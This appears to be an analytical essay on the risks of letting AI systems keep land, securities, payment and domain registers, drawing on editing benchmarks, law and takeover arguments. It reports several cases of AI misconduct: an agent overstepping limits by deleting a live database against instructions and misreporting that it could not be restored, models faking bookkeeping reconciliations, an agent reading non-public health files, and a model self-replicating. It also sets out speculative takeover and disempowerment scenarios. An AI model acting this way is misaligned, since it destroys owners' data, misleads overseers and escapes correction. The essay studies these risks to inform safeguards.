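The best evidence on how language models would handle a long-lived record comes from a test of document editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting, genealogy and programming.

It is hard to mark thousands of edited documents by hand, so the researchers used pairs of instructions that cancel out. One document was the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation:

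1. A model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the same model receives those files and merges them back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original. It ignores harmless differences, such as formatting, and gives a score of 100% if the content is the same.

Each document went through ten such round trips with different instructions, for a total of 20 edits. The documents were at most a few thousand words long, and the model also received some related files that it didn't need.

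| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe error after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three strongest models lost a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. About 80% of the damage came from severe errors, meaning round trips that lost at least 10 points. Models often copied a document almost perfectly several times and then ruined part of it in one step.

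Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to detect in a register. Counting the plots in a list would show that a model had dropped Iris's plot, but not that it had put Karl's name beside her plot, just as comparing totals doesn't show that the clerk has moved shares between two customers.

Laban and colleagues also varied the conditions, using OpenAI's models:

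- **Tools.** Four models could read and write files and run code, as an agent would. All four did worse, by 6 points on average, though GPT-5.4 lost only 3.
- **Size.** GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 edits to documents of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), but 59.9% at 10,000 tokens.
- **Length.** After 100 edits, GPT-5.4 had fallen below 60%, and none of the models tested had stopped losing content.
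- **Irrelevant files.** Without them, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%.

A registry that ran only a short pilot could choose the wrong model. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 scored 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1%.

An AI system would not need to copy out all 27 million titles to update a land register, so the result doesn't mean that it would ruin a quarter of them. A database changes only the rows that a command specifies, and fixed rules can reject a command that makes no sense. The researchers used a basic set of tools and say that better ones might help. The models did best with code and with repetitive, highly structured documents, and a register is more like these than like a novel. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields that most of the 19 models handled almost without loss.

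OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and newer models are now available, so the test scores are a poor guide to what the best model can do today. The finding that errors are rare, large and hard to see will probably hold for longer, because it was true of strong models as well as weak ones.

Penrose, a company that sells accounting software, published a test in 2025 that comes closer to keeping a register. AI models closed a real software company's books each month for a year, starting each month from their previous month's result. The best models did well at first, but their mistakes accumulated from month to month. Some then used unrelated transactions to make the balances match. This is a vendor's test of one company's accounts, so the exact scores shouldn't count for much. But the behaviour would undermine reconciliation,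 which depends on nobody inventing explanations for differences.

An AI agent that got 99.9% of HM Land Registry's 4.6 million changes a year right would still make 4,600 wrong entries. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so a fair comparison needs their error rate. HM Land Registry's annual report gives an 11.7% improvement in the quality of new entries, but it doesn't show how many were wrong to begin with.

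### Instructions and permissions

An AI agent with write access can also do damage with a single command. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which sells AI programming tools. Although he had told the agent not to change anything, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. According to its replies, the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

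Lemkin had told the agent not to make the change, but its account still had permission to make it. A registry can avoid that particular mistake by limiting what the account can do, as DTC did with the software for its token pilot. The same danger exists without AI. The Post Office's Horizon system followed fixed rules, but it had no such limits on its engineers.

Limits on what AI agents can read can also fail. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Such files contain the kind of personal details an impostor needs to sell somebody else's house.

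### Who decides when no person does?

A Danish program registers mortgages without an official considering them. European law allows this within limits. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that protects the person's interests, or made with the person's explicit consent. A land registry would normally need the exception for decisions authorised by law.

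A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person gives final approval. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's credit scores. Banks made the final decisions on loans, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the banks relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a registry whose employees routinely confirm a model's suggestions could be making automated decisions. The SCHUFA case concerned refused credit, though, and a court might see less harm in a tool that copies names from a deed a notary has already checked.

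Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person, let them comment on and challenge the decision, and provide a human to reconsider it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, are more precise about which software may decide cases. A public authority may decide a case automatically only if nothing in it requires individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The program must follow rules that people wrote beforehand, so a language model couldn't reach the decision itself. The authority must formally approve the system before using it and name who is responsible. A person who doesn't get what they asked for must generally be able to have an official review the result free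 of charge. The Danish system, in which software applies rules to standard documents and lawyers handle unusual text, would fit this scheme well.

Without a rule like Finland's, courts can struggle to establish that a decision was made. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian case, the tax office sent a taxpayer a letter generated from a template, indicating that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest, and the court ruled against him by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion in their mind, and that no official had decided to waive the interest. The dissenting judge thought the law had to adapt to the way authorities now work.

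A buyer who relies on a land register is safer than Mr Pintarich was. In England, registration makes the buyer the owner even if nobody considered the application. The former owner doesn't have to identify a decision-maker either, because a mistake can be corrected whether a caseworker or a program made it.

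## What could an AI system that runs a register do to people's title?

A court can correct a false entry only if somebody notices it, can prove it is wrong and can get it changed. An AI agent with write access could interfere with each of those steps. No operator described so far has disclosed letting such an agent change ownership, so the best guide to what one could do is how the registers already work.

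### Mistakes, misuse and aims of its own

The simplest danger is that the system makes mistakes. The operator wants to correct them, so they are usually the easiest false entries to undo. But there can be many of them, because a program repeats the same mistake in every similar case.

A person can also misuse the system. A fraudster today has to get each false application past the registry. In one recent case, HM Land Registry found and cancelled 29 linked applications in London and the South East after a report to its fraud line about several addresses. In April 2025 a court sentenced the main offender to ten years in prison. Somebody who could give the system orders might not need to submit any applications, so investigators would have none to link. That person could be an intruder, an employee or a government, like Russia's in the occupied parts of Ukraine. HM Land Registry reported that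 its risk from cyberattacks rose in 2025–26 and was above the level it is willing to accept.

Finally, the system could pursue an aim of its own, consistently working towards a result that nobody running it chose. The aim could be mundane. If an operator judges its system by how few entries need correcting, the system can score well by making accurate entries, but also by refusing requests for correction, much as some models in Penrose's bookkeeping test forced the accounts to balance. A more ambitious system might favour people who help to keep it running, though that is conjecture.

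When someone loses a house through a false entry, the operator has to find out whether the cause was faulty software, a dishonest employee or an AI system pursuing its own aim. In the first two cases, the operator can repair the software or remove the employee's access, then use the same system to correct the entries. In the third, somebody else has to make the corrections. Random checks also become less useful, because they are good at measuring random errors, and the system's false entries would not be random.

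### An hour, a month and a year

The damage would spread quickly in the earlier examples if an AI agent ran each register and nobody intervened. Iris owns a house in England, Anna holds shares through a broker called North, Carla has a bank account at East, and Eva sells cakes through evascakes.com.

| What the system does | Within an hour | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land: registers Karl as owner of Iris's house | Karl is the legal owner, and Iris has probably noticed nothing | Karl can sell the house or borrow against it | If the house was empty, a buyer may live there and be able to keep it |
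| Land: refuses to register Iris's buyer | No effect | The buyer lives there and waits, as many buyers do | The buyer has trouble selling, borrowing or ending a tenancy |
| Land: blocks Iris's correction | No effect | Iris can't sell | Iris may still live there, but a resale would weaken her case |
| Shares: moves North's shares to another firm | The transfer becomes final that evening | The other firm may have sold them | The buyers keep the shares, and North has a claim for money |
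| Shares: refuses North's deliveries | The deliveries wait | North can't complete its customers' sales | North has probably gone out of business |
| Shares: refuses to return North's shares | No effect | North has to buy replacements | North bears the loss, or its customers do if it is insolvent |
| Money: sends Carla's $1,000 to a stranger | The money is at another bank | The stranger has spent it, but East still owes Carla | Carla may have lost her claim if she never complained |
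| Money: refuses Carla's payments | Her card fails in a shop | Her rent is late | She may have lost her home |
| Money: blocks Carla's refund | She is $1,000 short | She can complain to a regulator or sue | The result depends on the records she kept |
| Names: sends Eva's visitors to a stranger | Some visitors and emails go astray | They all do | Her customers may have left for good |
| Names: refuses Eva's renewal | No effect until the name expires | The name may lapse | Somebody else may hold it |
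| Names: refuses to restore Eva's entry | Her site stays down | Her customers buy elsewhere | A court can return the name, but not the lost trade |

An AI system that changed the register would take longest to deprive people of land, because a change in a database doesn't move anyone out of a house. If the register wrongly shows Karl as the owner of Iris's house, she should get the title back while she lives there and he doesn't. Slow registration can also hide a refusal, because a buyer whose application the system had set aside without telling them might blame the delay on the registry's backlog.

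For shares, the main check is that other firms keep their own books. If the system at DTC moved North's shares, North would find out the next time it compared its books with DTC's. That comparison would not reveal a false entry in North's own books that moves shares from Anna to Ben, so Anna has to spot that on her statement.

Carla's money can leave her account within minutes, but East generally still owes it to her if she didn't authorise the payment. That helps her only if someone other than the system decides whether she authorised it.

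Eva has the least protection in the first few days. If her registrar's system made the false entry, the registry can restore the correct one, as Verisign did for perl.com. If the registry's own system is at fault, the registrar still has her customer record, but ICANN's emergency operators take over when a registry's services stop working, so a registry that answered quickly but falsely wouldn't trigger that procedure.

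### How many false entries could the courts handle?

HM Land Registry received 4,615,622 applications to change the register in 2025–26. These are applications, not sales or entries, and they exclude 544,571 bulk updates, such as a bank changing its address on all its mortgages. The total includes 67,490 first registrations, 156,067 new leases and 167,957 sales or other transfers of part of a plot. The other 4.2 million are updates to existing titles, from a change of owner to the removal of a dead person's name. A false entry could therefore be as minor as a misspelt name or as serious as the theft of a house.

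The registry does not publish the share of new entries that are wrong, so the rates below are assumptions. It is also an assumption that each application leads to one entry. The comparison is with disputes that already reach a tribunal. The registry refers a case to the land registration tribunal when somebody objects to an application and the registry thinks the objection has some basis. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The work of the Land Registration Division* puts these referrals at over 1,100 a year, including arguments about boundaries and rights of way. That page is undated, but the same body's *Senior President of Tribunals' Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the number of land registration cases as relatively stable.

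| | If 0.1% of applications lead to a false entry | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| False entries a year | 4,616 | 46,156 |
| False entries each working day | 18 | 180 |
| Compared with 1,100 tribunal cases | 4 times as many | 42 times as many |
| Compared with 162 similar indemnity claims | 28 times as many | 285 times as many |
| Compensation at £11,370 each | £52 million | £525 million |

The table includes only 162 of the 775 indemnity claims paid in 2025–26, because most of the others did not affect ownership. Those 162 were for wrong or missing register entries (80), land wrongly included in or left out of a title (77) and fraud (5).

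The compensation estimate is the roughest because it uses the average cost of the 80 claims for wrong or missing entries. Many false entries would cost nothing if somebody corrected them quickly, but the five fraud claims cost about £187,000 each. At 1%, the bill would be more than the registry's £500.6 million income for the year.

Most false entries would never reach the tribunal, because the registrar can correct an entry himself if nobody objects. But the tribunal's caseload would still double if one in four of the 4,616 false entries led to a dispute, or one in 42 of the 46,156.

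These error rates aren't extreme. The Dutch land registry has an error rate of about 0.3% for most information, and Dutch homeowners have not lost their houses in large numbers. The number of errors that name the wrong owner matters more than the overall rate. If a system's errors are rare but large, like those in Laban and colleagues' test, more owners could lose their title even though the system has a lower error rate than people.

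At 1%, or 180 false entries a day, people would probably notice the rise and the registry would freeze the register. The registry returns each completed application to the customer, usually a conveyancer, who is likely to see a mistake in a client's entry. It now receives about four new indemnity claims each working day. If a tenth of the people affected complained promptly, there would be another 18 complaints a day, and staff would see the difference within a week or two. At 0.1%, there would be about two more a day, which staff could put down to chance.

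Errors on titles that nobody is selling could last much longer. HM Land Registry's Property Alert service had just over 900,000 accounts in March 2026. If each covered one title, owners would be watching about one title in 30. The registry identified 86 fraudulent applications in 2024–25, or 0.0019% of the total. False entries at a rate of 0.1% would be about 50 times as common as the fraud it catches.

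A freeze would also hurt people whose entries are correct. In 2025–26 the registry received around 424,000 requests, or about 8,000 a week, to fast-track an application because a delay was causing legal, financial or personal problems. In a freeze, all such applications would wait, along with the corrections. The registry could keep the register open by giving the work back to caseworkers, if it still had enough of them.

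### A register that nobody can run by hand

An AI system that never makes a false entry could still become impossible to remove if the staff forget how to do its work.

An English caseworker completes an average of 11.4 applications, apparently per day. At that rate, processing the 18,000 that arrive each day would take about 1,600 caseworkers. The registry has 7,193 employees, so it could perhaps do this now. Suppose it instead automated as much as Denmark, where people handle one application in eight, and kept only the 200 caseworkers needed for those. If the system then failed, they could complete about 2,300 applications a day. Simple applications take less time, but even if the caseworkers worked twice as fast, three-quarters of each day's applications would go unprocessed and the queue would grow by about 280,000 a month.

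The remaining caseworkers would probably also be less able to judge whether the system was right. New staff usually learn on easy cases before moving to complex ones, so automating the easy cases removes that training. HM Land Registry says that its software for comparing documents frees caseworkers for more complex work, which is a benefit while they remember how to compare documents themselves. A caseworker who has only ever seen the software's answer has little basis for disagreeing with it. British and Finnish law give people the right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, but that right would then protect them much less.

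England's registry is not losing these skills at present. More than 1,400 of its staff took part in its training programmes in 2025–26, its largest such investment in a single year. In Legal Futures' *Land Registry misses targets on tackling errors and productivity*, the registry accepts that building up caseworkers' skills has lowered output in the short term, but argues that it will bring "greater resilience in the future". Each year that the software works well makes this spending harder to justify, because the registry has to budget for training every year but sees the benefit only when the software fails.

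Denmark has gone further, and in 2021 the Danish Court of Land Registration wrote that if its system breaks down, "there is no alternative". Danish notaries have almost no role in registering land, so no outside profession could take over part of the work the way Ukraine's notaries did with wills. The system had also been so reliable that the court's staff had never needed to work without it.

An operator in that position can't easily switch off its system, even with good reason to distrust it. The operator also has little bargaining power with its supplier. Slovakia's land office stayed with its existing supplier even after the ransomware attack.

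Keeping people in practice might not take many staff. If English caseworkers processed a random 2% of applications without seeing the system's answer, they would handle 360 a day, which would take about 32 people. The registry could also compare their results with the system's to measure the system's errors regularly. These caseworkers couldn't run the register alone, but they could train others.

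### When the operator's power is decisive

An operator comes close to deciding who owns what when four conditions hold together, whether the operator is an AI system or a government office:

- **Entries take effect by themselves.** Eva's visitors go wherever the registry's data sends them, but somebody has to change the locks on Iris's house.
- **Nobody else has an independent copy.** Synapse's customers couldn't show their balances because the banks had relied on Synapse's ledger.
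- **Corrections go through the same system.** If the system that made a false entry also handles the complaint, it can refuse to change it.
- **Enforcers rely on the same record.** When judges and police accept the register without asking for anything else, an owner with good evidence may still lose.

The Post Office's Horizon system met the last three of these conditions fairly well. Its entries didn't take money from subpostmasters automatically, but that made little difference to people like Lee Castleton, because the court believed the ledger. Whether entries take effect automatically mainly determines how fast an owner loses, and the owner's chance of recovery depends more on those who enforce the entries.

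An independent copy of the register doesn't help much if the people who enforce title ignore it. Ukraine still has its own records of homes in Mariupol, but the courts there follow Russia's register. Unlike the owners in Mariupol, the Reverend Hall in Luton could go to a court that would look at evidence from outside the register.

Separate records can also easily lose their independence without anyone intending it. A payment from Carla to David appears in the books of two banks and the Federal Reserve, so a false entry in one ledger should conflict with the others. If the same AI system kept all three, it could make the same mistake in each or deliberately make them agree, and reconciliation would not reveal the false entries. Using one system for both a registrar and a registry would likewise remove much of Eva's protection.

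According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, British tribunals are exploring whether AI tools can extract details from case papers, partly because they are short of the legal officers who read those papers. That is a sensible use of AI, but a tribunal that relied on the land registry's own system to read the evidence would be a poor check on that system.

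## Does human ownership limit AI systems that keep the records?

Some people think that depending on AI would not make a takeover by AI systems any easier, because people would still own everything. An AI system might do the land registry's work, but Iris would own her house and the government would own the registry. This argument combines three claims:

- Owners can dismiss an AI system or replace it with another.
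- Courts and police will side with the owner when the record is wrong.
- AI systems themselves gain from respecting property, so they have little reason to take it.

*On owning galaxies*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, rejects this kind of argument. It attacks the belief that shares in AI companies will one day buy their holders whole galaxies. It calls property rights "entries in government databases that are already routinely ignored", which last only while somebody powerful upholds them. Ownership records for homes in occupied Mariupol fit that description, but there a government with soldiers and courts ignored the entries, whereas the post is about AI systems far more capable than today's.

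### Dismissing the system

Iris owns her house but not the register, so she can't dismiss the system that keeps it. At best, she could move to another operator if one existed.

| | Can the owner move to another operator? | Who can replace the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Iris's house | No, because England has one land register | HM Land Registry, or the government |
| Anna's shares | She can change brokers, but DTC stays at the top of the chain | DTC, under the SEC's supervision |
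| Carla's money | Yes, if her bank releases it | The bank |
| Eva's domain name | She can change registrars, but only Verisign keeps the .com list | Verisign, or ICANN by appointing another registry |

Carla has the most choice, and even she needs the old system to make one last payment correctly. For the others, the operator decides whether to dismiss the system. To do so, it needs an administrator's account that the system can't close, a copy of the data that the system can't alter, and staff or a rival system to take over the work. An operator could find out whether it has these by switching the system off for a day and working from the copy. The Danish Court of Land Registration, which wrote in 2021 that it had no alternative to its system, would probably fail that test.

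If a company operates the register, its shareholders can replace the managers who chose the AI system, but a register also determines who those shareholders are. Verisign is a listed company, so most of its shares are presumably in DTC's accounts. If one AI system ran both DTC and Verisign, shareholders who wanted to vote out Verisign's board would depend on that system's list of who may vote.

*On owning galaxies* describes a chief executive who has made a powerful AI system loyal to himself, and asks whether he would step down because the board had a legal right to remove him. The best reply to the post is that he would struggle to make the system loyal to him in the first place. Developers train their models to follow a written specification, and to change it to serve himself he would need the help of staff who could refuse, resign or tell the government. The commenter compares him to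 a hospital director who wants his staff to poison the patients he dislikes.

Others answered that an executive can appoint loyal people over time, as Stalin did, and that models that cheat on programming tasks are already not following their specifications. One commenter suggested a quieter method, in which the executive would keep a copy of the company's secret key and arrange for the system to obey the latest specification signed with it. The specification would then have the same weakness as a land register, because whoever could post a new version would control the system.

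### Whose side a court takes

In England, even without AI, a false entry in the register can make Karl the legal owner of Iris's house, so it is inaccurate to say that a court will side with the owner. Courts can reverse such an entry if the judge is willing to doubt the register and officials carry out the judgment. This remedy can fail even with no AI in the courtroom, as it did for Lee Castleton.

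Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what happens when the officials are no longer people. They argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them:

1. Governments need taxes, so they have a reason to keep people productive and reasonably content.
2. They need soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order or stand aside when others rebel.
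3. People write the laws and apply them with some discretion.

If AI systems do most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits. It can also use AI to replace many of the people who might refuse an order. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret may become too complex for citizens to follow, and any review of those systems may depend on more AI. People might still vote and win court cases, but with less and less effect. This can happen without any AI system planning a takeover, because governments and companies have their own reasons to automate.

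For Iris, this means an entry could take effect on a house as directly as it does on a domain name. Today, Karl needs a court order and people to carry it out, and at each stage somebody may ask why a woman with a drawer full of documents is still living in the house. If software issued the order and machines changed the locks, she could be evicted without anyone asking. For an occupied house, the claim about courts therefore fails only if AI also does the enforcing. By contrast, Eva can lose the use of her domain name without any enforcement, and Anna's shares may already belong to a protected buyer by the time she sues, when a human judge can only award her money.

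The evidence for this future is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to countries that live on oil, whose governments can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. But Norway has a lot of oil and very secure property rights, so oil money alone doesn't determine the outcome, and the institutions a country builds beforehand probably matter a good deal. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that the share of American output paid to workers has stayed at about 60% for more than a century. A lasting fall in that share would be one sign that their argument had begun to apply.

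### Peace through trade

The claim that AI systems gain from respecting property has the most developed theory behind it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein begin with a world in which AI systems have goals of their own but no legal rights. People can switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, so each side has a reason to act against the other first. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

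Invented scores show how this works:

| | The AI system holds back | The AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People hold back** | People 2, AI 2 | People 0, AI 3 |
| **People attack** | People 3, AI 0 | People 1, AI 1 |

People score higher by attacking whether the AI system holds back (3 instead of 2) or attacks (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the AI system, so both attack and each scores 1, when each would have scored 2 if both had held back.

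Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue for damage, as companies do. The two sides could then trade, which makes peace worth more. Suppose trade adds 2 points for each side when both hold back. Peace is now worth 4 and a surprise attack still only 3, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want many small deals over a long period, so that each side learns what to expect.

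In these scores, the gain from trade must be more than 1 for peace to score higher than attacking. Salib and Goldstein assume that AI systems would want to buy human labour, for example to maintain data centres. If robots do that work more cheaply, the gain shrinks and the dilemma returns. Whether people will still have something to sell is an empirical question, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that in almost every kind of work they won't.

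### Property without human work

Guive Assadi tries to do without that assumption in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He would give rights to wages and property only to AI systems whose goals stay the same from one task to the next. He thinks today's systems don't meet that condition. If such systems had these rights, people might do no work and live on what they own.

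He argues that AI systems would leave human owners alone because each system would worry about its own property. He gives the example of Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks they don't mainly because people everywhere would then worry that their own property could be taken next, and would stop working and investing. He also cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops and, by his figures, industrial output fell by about 80%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse the seizures caused.

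In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan objected to Assadi that Alaskans produce things and resemble other Americans, whereas people in this future would produce nothing. AI systems could adopt a rule that only the useless lose their property, which would not threaten any useful system.

Assadi replied that better systems will eventually make every AI system obsolete, and it will then live on its savings as people do. A system that is useful today therefore has good reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob the obsolete. The most advanced systems might have nothing to fear for themselves, but they would still depend on weaker ones that might refuse to work.

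This answer is ingenious, but it depends on AI progress continuing for a long time. Filan pointed out that engineers might upgrade AI systems instead of replacing them, in which case A would never retire. He also noted that people kill animals even though animals don't want to die. Assadi answered that animals can't bargain or respect others' rights, and that few people have worried about setting an example for stronger beings, whereas AI systems will know that stronger ones are coming.

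Filan also objects that if AI systems keep their wages, companies have little reason to pay for building them, so the proposal might amount to a pause in AI development. Assadi expects companies to train systems that want to hand over their wages, and suggests that a company could also keep a fixed share of what its system earns. But Filan noted that a company that can train a system to give away its wages can presumably train it not to steal. Property rights would then add little to people's safety. Assadi agreed that the proposal would be pointless if such training were certain to work forever, but he sees the rights as insurance because later generations of AI may drift away from the goals of the first.

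Two of his premises are empirical, and he names them himself:

- **AI systems gain power gradually.** A single system that suddenly overtook everyone would have no other systems to reassure. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%. This is a personal estimate, and he calls the data behind it extremely noisy.
- **AI systems find it hard to act together.** If they could all trust each other completely, they could rob people and agree to stop there. Assadi doubts that they will, because a system can't prove its intentions by showing its code when nobody can read a neural network.

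His hardest historical case is Tasmania, where British settlers took the whole island in the 19th century and killed many of its people. He concludes that the danger is greatest when a much stronger society arrives suddenly.

### A theft that looks like a sale

Assadi's argument doesn't cover a problem that arises when an AI system keeps the register. The fear of being next protects people only if other owners can see that a theft has taken place. Everybody knew when the Bolsheviks took a factory, but when a system changes the recorded owner from Iris to Karl, the register shows an ordinary sale and confidence in property doesn't fall.

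A commenter on *On owning galaxies* expects AI systems to keep some convention of respecting prior possession, and to be wary of breaking it even against the weak. The comment draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on animals that compete for territory. Animals that defend what they already hold, and give way when another got there first, do better than animals that always fight or always retreat. Wolf packs, for instance, mostly stay out of each other's territory. But the convention works only if both sides can tell who got there first. People rely on registers to tell them this for land, shares and domain names, so a system that can edit the register can take the property while appearing to respect the convention.

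Assadi's proposal might still make such a theft harder. If AI systems from several developers held shares through the same depository, they would have their own savings to protect, and they could check entries more often than Anna reads her statement. They would quickly notice a system that falsified entries at random. A system that took only from people could go unnoticed, unless the other systems could also see people's entries and cared what happened to those people.

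The number of AI systems that can check a particular register therefore matters more than the number in the world. Assadi thinks one system is unlikely to dominate the whole economy, but a single system could easily run a country's only land register, where it would have no rival to coordinate with.

### Keeping the house and losing the say

People could also keep every asset they own and still lose control. The European aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with control of politics and most of the land, which was the main form of capital. Within one or two centuries it became a minor force, often without violence. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners didn't understand well enough to invest in or to charge the full price for. The people who ran the new businesses knew more about them than the investors did, and kept much of the profit.

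People who own capital in an economy run by AI systems could lose their share of wealth in the same way. Suppose they own everything at the start and total wealth keeps doubling, but AI systems keep part of what people's capital earns. If people keep 99% of those earnings, their share of all wealth takes about 138 doublings to fall to half. At 90% it takes about 14. If they keep only 50%, they have 42% of all wealth after three doublings. How much they would keep is an empirical question, and investors today already leave a good deal of their earnings to founders and managers.

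This argument is about influence rather than title. Iris might lose influence even if she were richer than ever and perfectly secure in her house. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people have plenty of money but a shrinking say in what the economy does. The argument matters for registers because people would need influence to get an unreliable system replaced. It also counts against letting AI systems own property, since they could then lawfully build up and keep wealth of their own.

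### Registers of AI agents

Some legal scholars want to register AI agents themselves, each with a person who answers for it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues published a detailed version of this proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026). They compare it to registering a company or a car, which identifies somebody responsible for harm but doesn't prevent it.

It would work in four steps:

1. A person or company registers an AI agent as its own and records what the agent may do.
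2. The registry issues the agent a digital credential.
3. When the agent tries to do something that matters, such as making a payment, software on each side checks the credential and compares the act with the recorded limits. It allows the act, refuses it or refers it to a person.
4. The responsible person can withdraw the agent's authority, and others then refuse to deal with it.

The scheme would also close a loophole that the legal scholar Noam Kolt has pointed out. Under ordinary agency law, an owner's liability can depend on how much control the owner had, so owners may be better off not controlling their agents. An owner who had recorded the agent's limits in advance could hardly claim later that they didn't know what it might do.

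It is usually clear who is responsible for a land registry's system. If HM Land Registry's own system made Karl the owner of Iris's house, everyone would know whose system it was. Human ownership of AI agents would help more with agents that deal with the registry from outside, such as one that files applications for a conveyancer. Even an agent that stayed within its limits could register a forged sale if the papers looked right.

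Other proposals are narrower:

- Kevin Werbach, an American legal scholar, suggests three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent an identifying number. The middle one records its function and who deploys it, in return for legal protection. The highest adds a bond that can pay for damage.
- The EU's AI Act already requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to enter them in a database. Blycha and colleagues object that the entry does nothing to govern how the system behaves, and that most AI agents probably fall outside the rule.
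- Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents.

Blycha and colleagues admit that their scheme protects people only in proportion to the share of agents that owners register. An unregistered agent could still break into computers and copy itself. They cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials. Others could refuse to sell such an agent computing power or pay it for work only if they had adopted the scheme themselves.

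Blycha and colleagues would let each government either run the register itself or accredit an independent body to do so. In either case, they want the operator to be independent of every company that builds or deploys AI, and to answer to a court or regulator for the accuracy of its records. But a company called Nooriam developed and maintains the technical standards, and anyone running such a register would rely on Nooriam to test and certify software. Blycha and colleagues suggest that Nooriam could hand the standards to an independent body as use grows, and they list the governance of the registry among their open questions.

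A register of agents would have the same weaknesses as a register of land. Anyone with write access could enter a false owner for an agent, raise the limits on what the agent may do, or cancel a rival's authority. The register's operator would probably want software to handle most of the entries, because agents can copy themselves far faster than people sell houses. If that software were an AI agent, it would need its own entry, and somebody other than the agent would have to be able to change that entry.
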